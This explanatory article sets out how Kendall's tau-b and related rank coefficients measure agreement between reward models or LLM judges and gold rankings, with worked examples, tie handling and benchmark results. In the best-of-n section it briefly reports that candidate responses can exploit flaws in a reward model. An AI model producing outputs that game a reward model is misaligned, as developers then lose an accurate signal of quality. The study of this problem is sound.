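# Kendall's tau-b for evaluating reward models and LLM judges against gold rankings

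## Comparing a judge's ranking with a gold ranking

Kendall's tau-b is a rank correlation coefficient that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, on a scale from −1 to 1, allowing for ties. Researchers use it to check the automatic graders that much of large language model training and evaluation now relies on. They rank several responses to a prompt, once by a trusted standard and once by the grader's scores, and calculate how well the two rankings match.

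Some of these graders are reward models, which give a response a numerical score and serve to train or select a language model's outputs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual way to make one. People or programs mark the better of two responses to a prompt, many thousands of times over, and training adjusts the scores until they predict those choices. The prediction follows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

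e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The alternative is an LLM judge, an ordinary language model with a prompt that tells it to score, compare or rank responses. A typical prompt, printed in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), tells the model to act as an impartial judge, explain itself briefly and finish with a score from 1 to 10. The word "judge" covers both reward models and LLM judges below.

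The gold ranking is the trusted standard. It may come from human grades, a program that checks whether answers are correct, or another source the researchers have reason to trust. Comparing a judge's verdicts with it is called meta-evaluation, because it evaluates an evaluator. The term is common in machine translation, where a yearly workshop has tested automatic quality metrics against human scores for over a decade (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023, *Ties Matter*). A more direct way to test a reward model is to train a language model with it and see whether people like the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the ultimate test but prohibitively expensive, so in practice developers use rankings instead.

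Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built *IF-RewardBench* from 842 instructions, most of which impose several constraints, such as a length limit or a required format. They sampled eight responses to each instruction from a single language model. Scripts checked whether the responses obeyed the constraints where possible, and annotators checked the rest. In the gold order, one response ranks above another if it obeys every constraint the other obeys and at least one more. If one response keeps to the length limit but breaks the format, and another does the reverse, neither ranks above the other. After a further round of human checking, the average instruction had about seven responses and eleven ordered pairs, roughly half of the 21 pairs that seven responses can form. Wen and colleagues then had 22 judges assess the same responses and calculated tau-b against the gold order. People reached 0.755,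 the best judge, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, reached 0.609, and no dedicated reward model got above 0.2.

### Why only the order is comparable

Suppose that people grade four responses, W, X, Y and Z, at 9, 7, 4 and 2 out of 10, and a reward model scores them 3.1, 4.0, −0.6 and −2.2. Subtracting 3.1 from 9 would not give a meaningful error. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to all four leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, given enough comparisons, training recovers the true reward only up to an added constant. The units also differ. X leads W by 0.9, which in the formula means a 71% chance that a rater prefers X, but there is no fixed way to convert that lead into points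 out of ten.

Each scale gives an order: the gold ranking is W, X, Y, Z and the judge's ranking is X, W, Y, Z. Strictly increasing transformations of the judge's scores, such as doubling them, adding 100 or taking exponentials, don't change its ranking. Squaring the scores would change it, because Z's −2.2 would move above Y's −0.6. Kendall's coefficient depends only on the order, so it is also invariant under strictly increasing transformations, a property listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric*.

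Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so such rescaling does affect it. It is also sensitive to outliers. In a made-up example by Deutsch and colleagues, adding one extreme point brought Pearson's coefficient to 0.99, while Kendall's was 0.82. They still advise reporting both when a linear match with the gold scores matters as well as the order.

Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only needs to get the order of responses right. Its purpose is to find good responses, so a reward that is correct up to a monotonic transformation should lead to the same choices as the true one. This is plainly true when picking the highest-scoring response from a set. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the gaps between scores affect how strongly training pushes towards one response over another. Malik and colleagues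 cite work by Razin and others in which the variance of a reward model's scores affected training results beyond the effect of its accuracy. Rank correlations use only the order of the scores, so they don't measure this variance.

### Kendall's coefficient

Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed a coefficient for two rankings of the same set of objects, and recommended it as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. It works pair by pair. A pair of responses is concordant if the judge and the gold ranking order it the same way, and discordant if they order it opposite ways. A pair tied in either ranking is neither. Write C for the number of concordant pairs, D for the number of discordant pairs and N for the number of all pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n responses. Kendall's original coefficient, now known as tau-a, is

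tau-a = (C − D) / N.

The four responses above make six pairs:

| Pair | Higher in the gold ranking | Higher in the judge's ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | W | X | discordant |
| W, Y | W | W | concordant |
| W, Z | W | W | concordant |
| X, Y | X | X | concordant |
| X, Z | X | X | concordant |
| Y, Z | Y | Y | concordant |

So C = 5, D = 1 and tau-a = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings would give 1 and exactly reversed rankings −1. When there are no ties, D is also the minimum number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn the judge's ranking into the gold one, in this case a single swap of X and W.

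Kendall showed how to tell whether a tau of 0.67 is high by correlating a fixed ranking with every possible ranking. Four responses have 24 possible orders, and their average tau with the gold ranking is zero. One order matches the gold ranking exactly, and three more differ from it only by swapping two adjacent responses, which gives a tau of 0.67. A judge that ordered the responses at random would therefore score 0.67 or higher one time in six. Because a result on one prompt is such weak evidence about a judge, benchmarks average over hundreds of prompts.

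### Tau and accuracy without ties

Many benchmarks report pairwise accuracy instead: of the pairs that the gold ranking separates, the share that the judge orders correctly. If neither ranking has ties, this is simply C/N, and every pair that is not concordant is discordant, so D = N − C. Putting that into Kendall's formula gives

tau = (C − (N − C)) / N = 2 × C/N − 1 = 2 × accuracy − 1.

In the example, the judge orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 83% and its tau is 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 0.67, as before. With eight responses there are 28 pairs. A judge that orders 21 of them correctly has an accuracy of 75% and a tau of (21 − 7)/28 = 0.5. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and a tau of 0. A tau of 0.5 means three pairs right for every one wrong, though readers used to percentages may mistake it for guessing.

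For the image benchmark in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), annotators ranked eight responses per prompt from best to worst, so the gold ranking has no ties. If the judge's scores are all different too, tau and accuracy carry the same information, and it doesn't matter which one is used. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) derive the identity between the two in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, for rankings of translation systems, where exact ties are very unlikely. They also note that the translation workshop adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021, following a paper that called it just "accuracy" and did not mention Kendall, although the workshop had used Kendall's coefficient the year before.

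The identity also helps interpret published figures. Wen and colleagues report 0.609 for the best judge and 0.755 for humans. Without ties, these would correspond to about 80% and 88% of pairs in the right order. The study's gold rankings leave many pairs unordered, so these percentages are only approximate.

For a given set of verdicts, tau and accuracy can disagree only because of ties or because researchers pool or average the pairs differently for the two measures. Suppose a judge correctly orders the two responses to one prompt, but gets only five of the ten pairs right for another prompt with five responses. The taus are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Pooling all eleven pairs gives an accuracy of 6/11, or 55%, which corresponds to a tau of 0.09. The pooled figure is lower because it gives the larger prompt ten times the weight of the smaller one, while the mean tau weights them equally.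 Averaging the accuracies by prompt gives 75%, which agrees with the mean tau.

This is useful when a benchmark has different winners under the two measures. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that the judge with the highest average Kendall correlation (0.4667, against 0.4663 for the runner-up) was not the strongest in pairwise decisions, and takes this as a sign that rank correlations capture something accuracy misses. They may, but the algebra leaves only three possible sources for the disagreement: ties, a difference in averaging, or a difference in the verdicts themselves. The verdicts can differ when a judge compares responses two at a time, because it may put W above X, X above Y and Y above W, which no ranking can reproduce. A lead of 0.0004 is also too small to show which judge ranks better.

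Some ties come from coarse rating scales. A judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 10 must repeat a score by the eleventh response, and usually does so much sooner. Other ties come from responses that are equally good. In the English-German translations that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, 53% of pairs had tied human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Tau-a includes tied pairs in N but gives no credit for them, so when there are ties it cannot reach 1, even for a judge that matches the gold ranking exactly. Tau-b corrects this by changing the denominator.

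### What people use a judge for

How much a wrongly ordered pair matters depends on how the ranking is used. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one that the judge scores highest, without changing the language model. To test this use, Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt, selected the one that each of 113 reward models scored highest, and graded the selected responses as the language model's answers. A larger n makes the candidates more likely to include a good response but also, as Frick and colleagues point out, one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. On a coding benchmark, they found many reward models whose top-scored responses got worse as n grew.

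Best-of-n uses only the judge's top-ranked response, but tau gives the top rank no extra weight. The judge in the worked example put X above W, so best-of-4 would return the second-best response. If it had swapped Y and Z instead, tau would still be 0.67, but best-of-4 would return the best response. *RMGAP* (2026) therefore reports a separate best-of-n accuracy, which credits a reward model only when it scores the preferred response above all the alternatives.

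Training uses more of the ranking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model produces responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Group relative policy optimization, one such algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces each according to how its score compares with the rest of the group, so errors in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking also affect training. Wen and colleagues argue for ranking on the grounds that a test of only the winner leaves out most of what the algorithm will use. Preference optimization trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse response, without the scoring loop. When a judge supplies the pairs, it needs to order the two responses in each pair correctly.

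Judges also rank whole language models. Researchers add up a judge's verdicts over many prompts, order the models by their totals, and compare that order with a human one. Frick and colleagues do this for 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses, and report a Kendall correlation between the two rankings. This system-level tau can be high even if the judge often errs on single responses, as long as the errors cancel out in the totals. It also depends on how researchers collect the verdicts. A common shortcut is to compare every model with one fixed opponent, the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), changing only the anchor moved the correlation with the human ranking by 0.19, and the worst anchor was the strongest model in the set, OpenAI's o3. A likely reason is that when nearly every model loses to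 the anchor, the verdicts show little about how those models compare with each other.

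## How tau-b is calculated

Tau-b uses the same pairwise comparisons as Kendall's original coefficient, but it also keeps track of which ranking each tie comes from. To calculate it, list every pair of responses and sort the pairs into five groups:

- C: concordant pairs
- D: discordant pairs
- T_g: pairs tied only in the gold ranking
- T_j: pairs tied only in the judge's ranking
- T_gj: pairs tied in both

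The five counts add up to N. The gold ranking separates P_g = C + D + T_j of them, because a pair that only the judge ties still has a gold order. In the same way, the judge separates P_j = C + D + T_g. The formula is

tau-b = (C − D) / √(P_g × P_j).

### A worked example

Suppose five responses, V, W, X, Y and Z, have gold grades of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and a judge scores them 4, 5, 4, 4 and 1. They make ten pairs:

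| Pair | Gold grades | Judge scores | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, W | 4, 3 | 4, 5 | D |
| V, X | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | T_j |
| V, Y | 4, 2 | 4, 4 | T_j |
| V, Z | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | C |
| W, X | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | T_g |
| W, Y | 3, 2 | 5, 4 | C |
| W, Z | 3, 1 | 5, 1 | C |
| X, Y | 3, 2 | 4, 4 | T_j |
| X, Z | 3, 1 | 4, 1 | C |
| Y, Z | 2, 1 | 4, 1 | C |

So C = 5, D = 1, T_g = 1, T_j = 3 and T_gj = 0. The gold ranking separates 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 pairs and the judge separates 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, which gives

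tau-b = (5 − 1) / √(9 × 7) = 4/√63 = 0.504.

Some manuals, including SAS's *The CORR Procedure*, calculate the denominator by subtracting each ranking's tied pairs from the total number of pairs. A group of t equal scores has t(t − 1)/2 tied pairs. The judge's three 4s make three tied pairs and the two gold 3s make one, so the denominator is √((10 − 1) × (10 − 3)), again √63.

The two versions of the formula count joint ties differently, and mixing them up gives wrong answers. A pair tied in both rankings counts toward both tie totals in the subtraction version, but toward neither T_g nor T_j in the version with P_g and P_j. Comparing the gold ranking above with itself should give 1, and it does: C = 9 and T_gj = 1, so tau-b is 9/√(9 × 9) = 1. Adding the joint tie to both sums under the square root would give 9/10. Developers of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, debated this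 point on their mailing list. One argued that the denominator must leave out joint ties to preserve a known property of the coefficient, that it equals a correlation of pairwise signs. In *Possible Error in Kendall's Tau (scipy.stats.stats.kendalltau)*, Tigelaar (2009) abandoned a different reading and wrote out the formula that now appears in SciPy's documentation.

### Why Kendall changed the denominator

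Ties keep tau-a below 1, and *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations* (2023), a linguistics paper, gives a short proof of the exact limit. Every pair is concordant, discordant or tied, so C equals N minus D minus the number of tied pairs. Substituting this into (C − D)/N gives

tau-a = 1 − (2D + tied pairs) / N.

Tau-a can't exceed 1 minus the share of tied pairs, even when no pairs are discordant. In the example, four of the ten pairs are tied in at least one ranking, so the limit is 0.6. The judge's tau-a is 0.4. Even the gold ranking scores only 0.9 against itself, because one of its pairs is tied.

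*The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (Kendall, 1945) addresses ties by comparing two existing coefficients, Student's and Woodbury's, and explaining when each is better. The coefficient now called tau-b replaces N in the denominator with the geometric mean of P_g and P_j. A ranking with ties has fewer pairs on which it can agree or disagree with another ranking, and the new denominator counts only those pairs. Two rankings with the same order and the same ties therefore score exactly 1.

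Tau-a is the average result of breaking all the ties at random, because a coin toss would make each tied pair equally likely to become concordant or discordant, leaving C − D unchanged on average. This makes tau-a useful when there is a true order without ties and the judge failed to find part of it. Urbano and Marrero, in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, distinguish this case, in which an observer's accuracy is measured against a true ranking, from agreement between two observers when no true ranking exists. Tau-b suits the second case and is symmetric, so swapping judge and gold doesn't change it.

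Evaluating a judge looks more like the first case, since there is a gold ranking. But ties in the gold ranking often mean that two responses are equally good, such as when both are correct. Breaking such a tie at random would introduce a false difference, which is a reason to prefer tau-b.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses tau-b for a similar reason. The researchers tested methods of ranking language models on 11 simulated models with known success rates, and deliberately gave two of them the same rate, 0.3642. They write that tau-b keeps such ties from artificially inflating the correlation. But tau-b is never closer to zero than tau-a, because neither P_g nor P_j can be larger than N. The paper's appendix gives a better reason, that tau-a may understate the correlation when there are ties.

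### Other coefficients from the same counts

Several other coefficients have C − D in the numerator, up to a constant factor, and differ in how they treat ties. In the example C − D is 4, so the whole difference comes from the denominator:

| Coefficient | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | N = 10 | 0.400 |
| Somers' D, judge given gold | P_g = 9 | 0.444 |
| Tau-c | 8.33 | 0.480 |
| Tau-b | √(P_g × P_j) = 7.94 | 0.504 |
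| Somers' D, gold given judge | P_j = 7 | 0.571 |
| Gamma | C + D = 6 | 0.667 |

Goodman and Kruskal introduced gamma in 1954. Its formula is (C − D)/(C + D), which leaves tied pairs out of the denominator entirely (*smartcor*, 2026). Among the pairs that both rankings separate, gamma is the share in agreement minus the share in disagreement. It is never closer to zero than tau-b.

Gamma has a serious weakness for evaluating judges, because a judge can avoid errors by tying the hard pairs. Suppose the judge in the example had scored the responses 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, separating only the worst response from the rest. Then C = 4 and D = 0, so gamma is 1. Tau-b is 4/√(9 × 4) = 0.667, because the judge ties five pairs that the gold ranking separates.

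Stuart's tau-c, from 1953, is meant for scales with different numbers of levels, such as a pass/fail grade and a score out of ten. With n responses, and m the number of distinct values in whichever ranking has fewer, SciPy's *kendalltau* documentation gives

tau-c = 2(C − D) / (n² × (m − 1)/m).

Half of the denominator, n²(m − 1)/(2m), is the number of separated pairs when n responses are spread evenly over m levels, which is the most that m levels can separate. The judge in the example uses three distinct scores and the gold ranking uses four, so m = 3. Half the denominator is then 25 × 2/6 = 8.33, and tau-c is 4/8.33 = 0.48.

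Tau-c can reach 1 when one scale is coarser than the other, but only if the responses are spread evenly over the levels of the coarser scale. If four of eight responses are right and a judge that gives no ties ranks all four above the wrong ones, tau-c is 16/16 = 1. If only one is right and the judge ranks it first, tau-c is 7/16, or 0.44, even though its ranking is again correct.

### Somers' D and the correlation of signs

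Somers' D, which is unrelated to the count D, corrects for ties in only one of the two rankings. Dividing C − D by P_g measures how well the judge ordered the pairs that the gold ranking separates. In the example, the judge ordered five of these nine pairs correctly, got one wrong and tied three, so Somers' D is (5 − 1)/9 = 4/9. Dividing by P_j instead measures how reliable the judge is when it separates two responses. It separated seven pairs, of which five were right, one was wrong and one was a gold tie, so the value is (5 − 1)/7 = 4/7. The two values are loosely like recall and precision in classification.

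Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics*, shows that tau-b is the geometric mean of the two, with their common sign:

√(4/9 × 4/7) = √(16/63) = 0.504.

The sign needs restoring because a square root is never negative. If D were larger than C, both values of Somers' D would be negative and so would tau-b.

Because tau-b combines the two values, it doesn't show whether a judge ties too many pairs or too few. A judge with the values reversed, 4/7 and 4/9, would have the same tau-b. Newson also points out that tau-a is easier to interpret. If two lecturers mark the same exam scripts and their tau-a is 0.7, the probability that they order two scripts the same way is 0.7 higher than the probability that they order them opposite ways. Each Somers' D can be interpreted this way for the pairs that one of the rankings separates, but tau-b has no interpretation this simple.

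Tau-b is also an ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated on pairs of responses instead of single responses. The pairs are entered in two tables, one for the gold grades and one for the judge's scores, each with a row and a column for every response. An entry is +1 where the row's response has the higher grade or score, −1 where it has the lower one, and 0 for a tie. In the example, V's row is 0, +1, +1, +1, +1 in the gold table and 0, −1, 0, 0, +1 in the judge's.

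Each pair appears twice in a table, once with each sign, so the entries average zero. Multiplying matching entries of the two tables and adding up gives 2(C − D) = 8. The squared entries add up to 2P_g = 18 in the gold table and 2P_j = 14 in the judge's. The correlation is

8 / √(18 × 14) = 0.504.

According to Vigna's *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014), Kendall used a definition of this kind in his 1945 article, starting from an observation by Daniels. This definition explains the square root in the formula. Dividing a covariance by the size of both sets of signs turns it into a correlation, and P_g and P_j measure those sizes. Newson notes that tau-a is the covariance of the same signs.

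### The ceiling

When the two rankings have different ties, tau-b can't reach 1. C − D is at most C + D, and C + D is at most the smaller of P_g and P_j, since each of those includes every concordant and discordant pair. Dividing by √(P_g × P_j) gives

tau-b ≤ √(min(P_g, P_j) / max(P_g, P_j)).

In the worked example, the maximum tau-b is √(7/9) = 0.882. Swapping the judge's scores for V and W would produce this value, because it would remove the only discordant pair and make C equal to 7.

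The ceiling isn't always reachable. Suppose two of four responses are right, and a judge marks one of those two right and the other three responses wrong. Then P_g = 4, P_j = 3 and the ceiling is √(3/4) = 0.866. But only two pairs are concordant, those between the response the judge passed and each of the two wrong ones, so tau-b is 2/√12 = 0.577. This is the highest tau-b a judge can get here if it passes only one response.

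Many reward models give every response a different score. P_j is then N, and the ceiling becomes √(P_g/N), which a judge reaches if it orders every gold-separated pair correctly. The ceiling is lowest when the gold ranking only marks responses right or wrong. Of the 28 pairs among eight responses, it separates only those with one right and one wrong response:

| Right responses out of eight | Pairs the gold ranking separates | Highest possible tau-b |
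|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 7 | 0.500 |
| 2 or 6 | 12 | 0.655 |
| 3 or 5 | 15 | 0.732 |
| 4 | 16 | √(16/28) = 0.756 |

A reward model that ranks the only right answer first among eight responses therefore scores 0.5, even though no ranking would be better for best-of-n. Two reward models tested on different prompts may also differ in tau-b only because one set of prompts was harder. Sampling more responses doesn't solve this. When half of them are right, the maximum tau-b falls towards √(1/2), or about 0.707, as the number of responses grows.

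*Rank Correlation Between 2 Variables* (Whitfield, 1947) extended Kendall's treatment of ties to comparisons between a ranking and a two-way split, by treating the split as a ranking with only two distinct values. *The Distribution of Kendall Tau-Coefficient of Rank Correlation in Rankings Containing Ties* (Sillitto, 1947) gave formulas for the maximum of C − D when only one ranking has ties.

Finer gold grades raise the ceiling, the highest tau-b that a method without ties can reach. If the eight responses fall into four grades with two responses each, the gold ranking separates 24 of the 28 pairs and the ceiling is 0.926. In the simulation by Hariri and colleagues, the 11 models make 55 pairs with one tie, so the ceiling is 0.991. In the English-German data of Deutsch and colleagues, 53% of pairs are tied, so a metric without ties could reach at most √0.47, or 0.69, over all pairs pooled.

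Vigna proves that tau-b is 1 exactly when the two rankings agree on every pair, ties included. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022), a medical statistics paper, therefore goes too far in stating that tau-b cannot reach ±1 when there are ties. By the inequalities above, reaching 1 requires D = 0 and T_g = T_j = 0, but it allows any number of joint ties as long as some pairs are separated. Joint ties earn no credit in tau-b, whereas tie-aware accuracy counts them as correct.

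Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) argue in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* that a coefficient should reach 1 whenever two variables never move in opposite directions. They call tau-b inferior to gamma because its ceiling keeps it from meeting this requirement, which gamma meets. Whether the ceiling is a defect when evaluating judges depends on what the gold ties mean. If two tied responses are equally good, a judge that separates them has made some kind of error, which gamma ignores. But a judge that ranks a clear correct proof above a clumsy correct one may have detected a real difference that a right-or-wrong gold ranking doesn't capture, in which case the ceiling unfairly limits the judge's score.

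### Spearman's rho

The other common rank correlation, Spearman's rho, replaces scores with ranks and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Tied responses share the average of the ranks they occupy. In the worked example, counting from the lowest score up, the gold ranks are 5, 3.5, 3.5, 2 and 1 and the judge's are 3, 5, 3, 3 and 1, so rho is 0.574.

Spearman's rho depends on how far each response is from its proper rank, while tau-b depends on how many pairs are in the wrong order. Newson says that rho can't be interpreted as a difference between probabilities, and that it became popular partly because it was much easier to calculate by hand. With four right and four wrong responses and a judge that never ties, rho can reach at most 0.873 and tau-b at most 0.756, so a rho from one benchmark is not comparable with a tau-b from another.

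### Software and its pitfalls

SciPy's `kendalltau` calculates tau-b by default, so `kendalltau([4,3,3,2,1], [4,5,4,4,1])` gives 0.504. The option `variant='c'` gives tau-c. The function has no option for tau-a, because both variants reduce to it when there are no ties. SciPy's `somersd` calculates Somers' D, which corrects for ties only in the first ranking, so putting the gold grades first gives 4/9. In R, `cor()` with the Kendall method also returns tau-b, while Stata's `ktau` reports both tau-a and tau-b.

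Both lists should run in the same direction. If the gold list contains ranks with 1 as the best and the judge's list contains scores with 10 as the best, the result will have the wrong sign. SciPy flattens a table into one long list by default, so a table with a row for each prompt produces a single coefficient that also compares responses to different prompts. Setting the `axis` option gives one coefficient per prompt.

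Passing the function a strict ranking instead of the scores themselves is also a mistake. Sorting the judge's scores and numbering the responses 1 to 5 breaks ties by their order in the file. If the file lists the example's responses from best to worst, the judge's three tied pairs all become correct, and tau-b rises from 0.504 to 7/√90 = 0.738. If it lists them from worst to best, all three become incorrect, and tau-b falls to 1/√90 = 0.105.

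Rounding errors can also break ties. Tau-b counts two scores as tied only if they are exactly equal, but computers store most decimal fractions approximately. Suppose a judge scores three criteria and a script adds them up. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6, so two responses that should have the same total are no longer tied. Rounding all scores to the scale's actual precision prevents this, as does adding whole numbers and dividing at the end. Treating scores as tied whenever they differ by less than some small amount is less consistent, because A may tie with B and B with C while A and C remain separate.

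Speed matters only for long lists. A program can check the pairs among eight responses one by one, but ten thousand pooled responses have about 50 million pairs. Knight's algorithm, from 1966, avoids listing the pairs, and its running time grows in proportion to n log n instead of n². Vigna, whose examples include a ranking of four million Wikipedia pages, describes the steps:

1. Sort the responses by gold grade, and those with equal grades by judge score. In the example this gives Z, Y, X, W, V, with judge scores 1, 4, 4, 5, 4.
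2. Count the tied pairs from the groups of equal values. There is one in the gold ranking, there are three in the judge's, and there are none in both.
3. Sort the list again by judge score and count how many exchanges of neighbours this takes. Moving the 5 past the last 4 takes one, so D = 1. A merge sort, which repeatedly combines two sorted halves, can count the exchanges as it goes: each time it takes an item from the second half, it adds the number of items still waiting in the first.
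4. Subtract from N the pairs tied in either ranking and twice D. This gives C − D = 10 − (1 + 3 − 0) − 2 × 1 = 4.

Step 1 needs the second sorting key because without it W could come before X. The judge's scores would then be 1, 4, 5, 4, 4, and the algorithm would count two exchanges, one of them for a pair tied in the gold ranking.

Tau-b is undefined if either ranking is all ties, because P_g or P_j is then zero and the formula divides by zero. This happens whenever all the sampled responses to a prompt are right, all are wrong, or the judge gives them all the same score. SciPy returns "not a number" for such a prompt, and anyone averaging over prompts has to decide how to handle these values.

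## Obtaining the gold ranking and the judge's ranking

Tau-b compares two lists of scores, and how researchers obtain those lists largely determines how many ties they contain. Gold scores have many ties when a benchmark marks responses right or wrong, but almost none when it averages several people's detailed grades. Some judges score each response separately, some compare responses in pairs, and some rank them all at once.

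### The gold ranking

Human grades are the most direct source of a gold ranking. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduces LongJudgeBench, which combines six datasets of long texts with several kinds of gold labels. For one dataset of research reports, three experts scored each report from 0 to 100 on four qualities, and the gold score is a weighted sum of these scores, averaged over the experts. Such averages rarely tie, so a report with 71.3 points ranks above one with 71.2. Since agreement among the experts was only 68%, part of the gold order is noise.

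People can also compare responses directly. For a medical dataset in LongJudgeBench, eight annotators compared systematic reviews two at a time on a five-level scale, coded from 0 (strong preference for one) to 4 (strong preference for the other). A pair counted as tied if the average was exactly 2. This happens when all eight annotators see no difference, but also when four strongly prefer one review and four strongly prefer the other. The creative-writing dataset has no gold ties because its makers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed and the scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3. This makes the gold order more reliable but excludes pairs that are close in quality.

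When a program can verify answers, as in mathematics and coding, the gold ranking usually has two levels, correct and incorrect. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes the correctness part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, which has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. Of the 496 pairs of responses to each prompt, 240 are tied in the gold ranking if half of the responses are correct, and 436 are tied if only two are correct.

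Checklists and rubrics divide quality into yes-or-no questions. A checklist usually gives each question equal weight, while a rubric assigns points. For *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li et al., 2026), legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria for 649 Chinese legal tasks. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults such as misleading advice. Each task has 19 criteria on average, and many point values are possible, so two responses are less likely to tie exactly than with a short checklist.

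Adding up points also settles every trade-off. If one answer reasons better and another gives safer advice, the experts' weights determine which ranks higher, or whether they tie. This always produces a complete order, but its quality depends on the weights. IF-RewardBench (Wen et al.) instead leaves such pairs unordered.

Expert rubrics are expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on 872 tasks, some of which they later discarded, while IF-RewardBench cost about $15,000 for 842 instructions. But researchers can reuse a rubric to grade new responses, whereas a human ranking covers only the responses that people saw.

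### The judge's ranking

The simplest method is to have the judge score each response separately. A reward model then rarely gives two responses the same score, but an LLM judge that scores in whole numbers often does. If the judge fills in a checklist instead, the score is the share of constraints met. A list of five constraints allows only six different scores, so any seven responses must include at least one tie.

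Running a judge several times and combining the results can improve its verdicts. Averaging makes the scale finer and removes ties, while a majority vote on each constraint leaves the number of levels unchanged. When Wen and colleagues used majority voting with GLM-4.6, an open-source language model, its tau-b for constraint checking rose from 0.422 with one run to 0.484 with five.

Another method is to have the judge compare every pair of responses and to score each response by its number of wins. For eight responses, this takes 28 comparisons, while scoring each response separately takes only eight judgments. If the judge is consistent, the best response wins seven comparisons, the next best wins six, and so on down to zero, so there are no ties. But if the verdicts form a cycle, with W above X, X above Y and Y above W, they don't determine which of the three is best.

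Whether such a cycle produces a tie depends on the scoring method. Counting wins gives three equal scores, and so does fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons at once. Elo ratings, which come from chess, may not. In the original version, all responses start with the same rating, and after each comparison the loser gives points to the winner, more of them if the result was an upset. Suppose that W, X and Y start at 1,000 and a comparison between equals moves 16 points. If W beats X, then X beats Y, and then Y beats W, the final ratings are

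W = 998.50, X = 1,000.74, Y = 1,000.77.

Y now ranks first only because its win came last. The same verdicts in a different order would produce a different ranking. Fitting all comparisons together removes this dependence on order.

The order in which a judge sees two responses can also affect its verdict. LongJudgeBench presented each pair in both orders. On creative writing, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs, and Kimi-K2.6 on 10.6%. Treating a contradiction as a tie would be reasonable, since the judge has shown no stable preference, but it would give some judges far more ties than others. Wen and colleagues instead randomized the order, which prevents a systematic advantage for either response but leaves the position effect in the verdicts as noise.

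The judge can also rank all the responses in a single list. *EvoRS* (2026) describes this as a way to sharpen distinctions between responses to the same prompt, and treats picking only the best one as a special case. A list without ties forces the judge to separate responses it would otherwise rank equally, so the prompt should allow shared ranks if the gold ranking has ties. Length also limits this method. The scientific surveys in LongJudgeBench average almost 29,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so a prompt with four of them contains about 115,000 tokens, not counting instructions or reference material.

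### IF-RewardBench

For IF-RewardBench, published in March 2026, Wen and colleagues collected about 24,600 instructions from existing benchmarks, real use and a language model that added constraints to simpler requests. After several rounds of filtering and checking, 842 remained. Sixteen language models wrote the responses, but all responses to a given instruction came from the same model, to limit style differences unrelated to following instructions.

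The gold order follows Pareto dominance, under which a response ranks above another only if it obeys every constraint the other obeys and at least one more. Two annotators then reviewed each preference and kept it only if both agreed it was correct. They removed pairs in which both responses broke a constraint but the lower-ranked one broke it less badly, and pairs in which the lower-ranked response was better written. They kept about 71% of the preferences. Responses with no remaining preferences were removed, which left 9,145 preferences among 6,011 responses.

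The judges performed two tasks. For constraint checking, they received the checklist and marked each constraint as met or not met, and the share of constraints met became the score. For overall judgment, they had no checklist. Dedicated reward models assessed the responses directly, while general language models compared every pair and Wen and colleagues calculated Elo scores from the results. The average tau-b scores include these:

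| Judge | Constraint checking | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not applicable | 0.133 |

The last row shows the best dedicated reward model. The human score of 0.755 is not a fair target for the reward models, because people only checked the constraints, while the models had to work out the constraints themselves.

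Every general model in the table that did both tasks scored lower without the checklist. For Gemini-3-Flash, the decline came entirely from multi-turn conversations and from instructions with system prompts. On single-turn instructions, it scored slightly higher without the checklist, at 0.589 against 0.561.

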